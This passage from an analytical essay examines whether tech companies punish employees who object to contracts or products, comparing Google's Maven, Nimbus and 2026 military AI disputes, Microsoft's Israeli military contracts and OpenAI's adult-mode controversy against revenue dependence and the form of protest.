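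Google gave up little revenue. The Intercept (2019) reports that the company had told staff Maven was "only" a $9 million project, or about $6 million a year. The annual figure was 0.1% of Google Cloud's 2018 revenue of $5.8 billion (Alphabet, 2020). But leaked emails showed that executives hoped Maven would grow to $250 million a year, equal to 4.3% of Cloud's 2018 revenue.

The concession was also narrow. Google did not promise to turn down other military AI contracts (The Intercept, 2018), and it was seeking a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract at the time. The company that took over Maven in 2019 used Google's ordinary cloud servers for some of the work. Google did publish principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025.

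Reports from 2018 describe resignations over Maven but no dismissals. Their numbers probably protected the signers, who made up about 4% of Alphabet's 98,771 employees. If replacing each one had cost $500,000, dismissing them all would have cost about $2 billion, though dismissing only a few organizers would have cost much less.

In 2019 Google dismissed two activists, Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, for allegedly breaking its data security rules. Abril (2020), in *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*, reports that the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) filed a complaint accusing Google of spying on organizing workers and then illegally firing the two. Four workers also said Google had fired them for activism that included opposing its work for US Customs and Border Protection. Google settled one of the 2019 cases while denying wrongdoing, according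 to Fortune (2021). An NLRB complaint is an accusation that a judge still has to rule on, so these remain cases of alleged retaliation. They suggest that Google was already taking a harder line on activists before its next big contract dispute.

### Google and Project Nimbus, 2024

Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract in 2021 to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. On April 16, 2024, employees who opposed the contract, called Project Nimbus, held sit-ins lasting nearly ten hours at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine of them for trespassing. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and eventually about 50 in total.

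Alba and Love (2024) report both sides' accounts in *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest*. Google said it had investigated each person individually and that the protesters had physically impeded colleagues, kept them out of company facilities and refused several requests to leave. One worker said the protesters had left when asked and had obstructed nobody, which is hard to reconcile with the arrests. Employees also said that some of the people Google fired had been outside its offices, in which case Google's explanation does not cover everyone it dismissed.

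About 50 workers complained to the NLRB that Google had punished them for "participation (or perceived participation)" in a peaceful protest, according to Quartz's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint*. By May 2026 the NLRB's *Recent Charges and Petitions Filings* listed the case as closed, without showing how it ended. A case can close because the parties settle, the workers withdraw or the agency finds too little evidence, so the dismissals count as alleged retaliation.

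American labor law protects collective action over working conditions, but it is unsettled whether that includes protests about how customers use a product. The workers argued that their protest was connected to the terms of their own work. An employee who objects to a contract may therefore have less legal protection than one who organizes for better pay.

### Did dependence or the form of protest change Google's response?

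Google expected $1.26 billion from Nimbus over seven years, or $180 million a year, according to internal documents described in Deccan Herald's *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Google Cloud took in $9.2 billion in the last quarter of 2023 (Alphabet (2025)), so Nimbus was worth about 0.5% of its revenue. A larger internal estimate, which included sales to Israeli banks and companies, was $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, which would be about 1.8% of Google Cloud's revenue.

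| | Value per year | Share of Google Cloud's revenue at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, as signed | $6 million | 0.1% |
| Maven, as executives hoped | $250 million | 4.3% |
| Nimbus, expected contract revenue | $180 million | 0.5% |
| Nimbus, with other Israeli customers | $660 million | 1.8% |

Whether Google relied more on Nimbus than on Maven therefore depends on which estimate managers had in mind. All four figures are well under 1% of Alphabet's total revenue, so by that measure both contracts were peripheral.

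Revenue does not measure how hard a contract is to leave, however. Google could end its part in Maven by waiting nine months, but a second internal report on Nimbus, described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), warned that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away". An Israeli finance ministry lawyer said the terms did not allow the company to end its service. Breaking the contract could have led to a lawsuit and worried other governments that bought cloud services from Google. In 2022 the Pentagon had chosen Google as one of four suppliers for a contract worth up to $9 billion.

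Cloud had also become more important to Alphabet, growing from about 4% of its revenue in 2018 to almost 11% in the last quarter of 2023. So Google had more reason to refuse the protesters in 2024 than in 2018, even though Nimbus itself was small.

That doesn't explain why Google dismissed the Nimbus protesters. The Maven protesters mostly signed a letter, while the Nimbus protesters occupied offices, and many employers would dismiss people for that whatever the subject. To separate the effect of Google's dependence on a contract from the effect of the form of protest, we need a case in which its staff objected to a valuable government contract by letter, as they did in 2026.

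### The letters on military use of AI, 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept terms that Anthropic had refused. Employees of both companies published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to keep refusing to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signers on February 27, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later reported nearly a thousand.

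The signers wanted something that some of their leaders already supported in public. The Decoder reports that Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, had voiced support for Anthropic's position before more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to him. In March, Dean and more than 30 other Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic in a brief to the court hearing its case against the government (Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Managers could hardly punish junior staff for a view that Dean had supported in a court filing.

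OpenAI and Google made deals with the military despite staff objections. OpenAI had said it supported Anthropic's limits, then agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Staff objected, at least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Google later agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". About 600 employees signed a letter against that deal when news of it leaked, and around a thousand had signed by early May, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so.

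Nolan reports no dismissals or other punishment of the people who signed. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had called the deal "Shameful" on X and was still described as an employee. But one of Turner's colleagues would talk to Fortune only anonymously, which suggests some staff saw a risk in speaking openly. A signer could have lost a promotion or a project without any journalist hearing of it.

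| Dispute at Google | Main form of objection | Reported dismissals | The contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | Letter and resignations | None | Google let it lapse |
| Nimbus, 2024 | Sit-ins | About 50 | Google kept it |
| Military use of Gemini, 2026 | Letter | None by early May | Google kept it |

The dismissals match how employees protested. Google's decision about the contract fits better with how much it stood to lose by stopping, since it had more to lose by refusing the Pentagon in 2026 than in 2018. The government's treatment of Anthropic showed what a company could lose by refusing. Google's rivals had also signed, so it would have been turning down work that they were willing to do.

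Employees also had less power by 2026. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. The employer's dependence on its staff, the other kind of dependence Near and Miceli describe, may therefore explain Google's refusal just as well as the contract's value does. Three cases are too few to show which explanation is better.

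The same former employee said Google had learned from Maven and made organizing harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher said that in May, some colleagues did not know the letter existed. If a company can keep an objection from spreading, it has less reason to punish the people who raise it.

Google was also trying to speed up its work on AI when it responded to the sit-ins. In *Building for our AI future*, a note to staff that month, Pichai announced that Google would concentrate its model building in one division. He ended the note by telling employees that Google was a business and not a place to disrupt coworkers or debate politics, because this was "too important a moment" for distraction. If this was why Google took a harder line, its dependence on its main models made it less tolerant of objections to other things. Near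 and Miceli's argument would miss this effect because it compares one practice with another.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military, 2025

Microsoft dismissed protesters and then gave them part of what they had asked for. Two workers said they were fired after disrupting a company celebration in April 2025 over its contracts with Israel's military (O'Brien, 2025). In May an employee interrupted the opening speech at Microsoft's conference for software developers and, according to a protest group, received a termination letter (Fortune, 2025). The week before, Microsoft had said that it sold AI services to the Israeli military but had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza.

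On August 6 The Guardian and two other outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft announced a review on August 15. Later that month protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company dismissed four employees for what it called serious breaches of its policies, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*.

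In September, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Hossam Nasr, a dismissed employee, called this a "significant and unprecedented win" but added that it affected only a small subset of services to one unit, according to *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, an Associated Press story republished by Value The Markets. Microsoft would lose almost nothing if the military moved the work to one of its hundreds of other accounts, and the company would not say how it would prevent that.

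This mixture of punishment and small concessions looks like what Luders calls vacillation, but Microsoft may have had separate policies for disruptive protest and for customers who break its terms. Smith said the company acted because of The Guardian's allegations, though he also told staff he knew many of them cared about the subject. The protesters had been making similar accusations for months without changing Microsoft's position, so the newspaper's evidence probably mattered more than the protests.

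Microsoft dismissed the protesters and partly agreed with them within a month, so the dismissals are a poor guide to how much it needed the services they opposed. A company that depended heavily on those services would have kept providing them.

### OpenAI's adult mode, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" for sexual content. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of OpenAI's rules for how people may use its products, told colleagues that she opposed it. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a leave of absence, according to Futurism and TechSpot, which cite The Wall Street Journal.

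OpenAI says it dismissed Beiermeister for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister calls the allegation "absolutely false". A company has to act on a credible discrimination complaint even when the accused person has recently criticized a product, so the timing alone proves little. It would help to know when the colleague complained and how OpenAI has treated other executives accused of similar conduct. Without that information, this is at most a case of alleged retaliation.

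OpenAI twice delayed its plan to allow erotic chats in ChatGPT. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it first wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment (Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026)). That same week it closed its video app, Sora, as part of a shift from what it called "side quests" toward business customers, TechSpot reports.

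The feature was therefore peripheral, at least by March. It had not launched, so OpenAI gave up only potential revenue, and the company avoided the legal trouble that sexual images had brought xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. Managers may have thought the feature more valuable in January. Altman, the chief executive, had also announced it himself, so anyone who opposed it was opposing him. If the objection contributed to the dismissal, Altman's rank explains this better than the company's need for the feature.

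Other employees also opposed adult mode, and the reports describe no action against them. This is some evidence for OpenAI's explanation, although Beiermeister was more senior than most of them and her job gave her more power to slow the feature down.

### Do peripheral objections fare better?

Google and Microsoft dismissed dozens of people who had protested against contracts that brought in a small part of their revenue. So a company can treat critics of a practice harshly without depending heavily on that practice. This is consistent with Near and Miceli's claim, which is only that dependence makes punishment more likely. But on this evidence, how employees protested, whether by signing a letter or occupying an office, predicts dismissal better than what they objected to.

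The comparison with disputes over the main models is uneven for the same reason, since nobody in those disputes had occupied an office. Korbak and colleagues say they were doing their jobs, and Gebru had written emails. A fair test would compare them with people who objected to contracts equally quietly. The closest group is the signers of the 2026 letters, none of whom is known to have lost a job. This fits the dependence argument, but the signers were protected by their numbers and the support of senior colleagues, while Korbak and Gebru had disputes with their managers as individuals. The OpenAI employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier petition are a better match for the letter signers, and reports describe no mass dismissals at OpenAI either.

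How much a company depends on a practice is a better predictor of whether it changes the practice than of how hard it retaliates. Google let a $6 million-a-year contract lapse, OpenAI dropped a feature that had not launched, and Microsoft cut off one customer's use of some services. Google kept Nimbus, which it could not easily leave. It also kept the Pentagon deal, and had reason to think that refusing it would hurt the company.

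Google's staff recorded estimates and terms before the protests, so we can judge the cost of stopping Maven and Nimbus without looking at what the company did later. To do the same for adult mode, we would need OpenAI's revenue forecast from October 2025, before anyone had objected.
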